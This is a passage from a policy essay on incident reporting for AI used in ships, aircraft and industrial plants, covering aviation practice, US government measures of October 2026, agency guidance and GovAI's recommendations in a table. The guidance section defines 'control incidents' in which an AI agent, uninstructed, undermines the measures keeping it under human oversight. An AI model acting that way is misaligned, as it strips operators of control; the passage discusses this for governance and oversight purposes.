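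Aviation's system of certified designs is harder to reproduce for AI. An aviation authority can compare a report with an approved design and order a change to every copy. If an AI provider retrains its model each month and no authority has approved any version, the office that receives a frank report may have nothing to compare it with and no way to order a correction. In that case, separating reports from liability would produce better information but might not make the product safer.

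Investigators take a long time to train, so the quickest course is to add machine learning specialists to the accident investigation bodies that already exist for ships and aircraft, and to give those bodies the right to examine models. Many other uses of AI have no such body. A new board for them could start with a few serious cases a year, and would probably need several years before people trusted it enough to talk to it.

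Even in aviation, protecting pilots who speak up doesn't ensure that manufacturers act on what they report. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* describes Boeing as a company whose culture encouraged irresponsible decisions, despite the industry's wider emphasis on safety.

Protection for individual reporters could therefore be extended to AI soon, with few drawbacks. Protection for companies needs more caution, and should depend on whether they report early and completely and preserve the evidence. Changing Article 73 would not help the cargo ship's remote operator, because the article doesn't apply directly to marine equipment or aircraft. Aviation staff already have protection as individual reporters, and seafarers would need it in maritime law.

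### What the US government did in October 2026

The US government responded to Anthropic's disclosures within days. Hoefer describes three steps. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately report any incident involving their models and act quickly to repair any damage. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. A day after that, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate advanced AI agents.

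It is unclear whether the announcement's "must" is legally binding. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such incidents.

The three agencies' guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit it or keep it under human oversight. An incident can qualify even if no outsider is affected, but not if an attacker's instructions were the main cause. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Companies can share information about both with the three agencies.

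The lost fishing boat fits neither category. The collision-avoidance system stayed within its authority but did its job badly, which is how detectors usually fail. The guidance also covers training and evaluation, not equipment in service.

Its procedures are more useful to an operator than its definitions. They include preserving evidence, keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstructing what the agent did, analysing root causes, writing a report, and strengthening controls before the system resumes work. A power plant could adopt that list almost unchanged. Requiring stronger controls before restart would be especially valuable where an operator is under commercial pressure to switch a system back on.

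### What GovAI's proposals offer an operator

GovAI makes seven recommendations for laws that cover frontier developers. None of them would apply to a shipping company, but a maritime, aviation or industrial regulator could borrow several.

| Recommendation | Value to the operator of a ship, aircraft or plant |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | High at sea and in industrial plants where the law requires reports only of harm. EU aviation law already does this |
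| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | High if extended to equipment makers. A provider that found in its laboratory that version 4.2.1 loses small boats would have to report it |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Moderate. Ships and aircraft have investigators, who would need access to models |
| Make it easier to establish which agent did something | Low for a single detector, higher for a plant where several agents can change the same settings |
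| Specify which data developers must preserve | High. The MASS Code doesn't define a complete record of an automated decision |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | Moderate. Providers might admit faults sooner, but the operator's staff need protection of their own |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | High. Shipping has no general rule that makes a provider show its correction worked |

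GovAI's last recommendation would help most with the cargo ship's problem, because it covers what happens after the report arrives. It also takes the most work to enforce, since someone at the authority has to read the plan, understand the model well enough to question it, and return months later to check the results.

Under both the US measures and GovAI's recommendations, developers would share information mainly with governments and other developers. A company that runs ships on a product built around one of those developers' models could be the last to hear of a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notification of "the right sets of actors". Those actors should include the people on watch when a fault could affect steering or a reactor's cooling.
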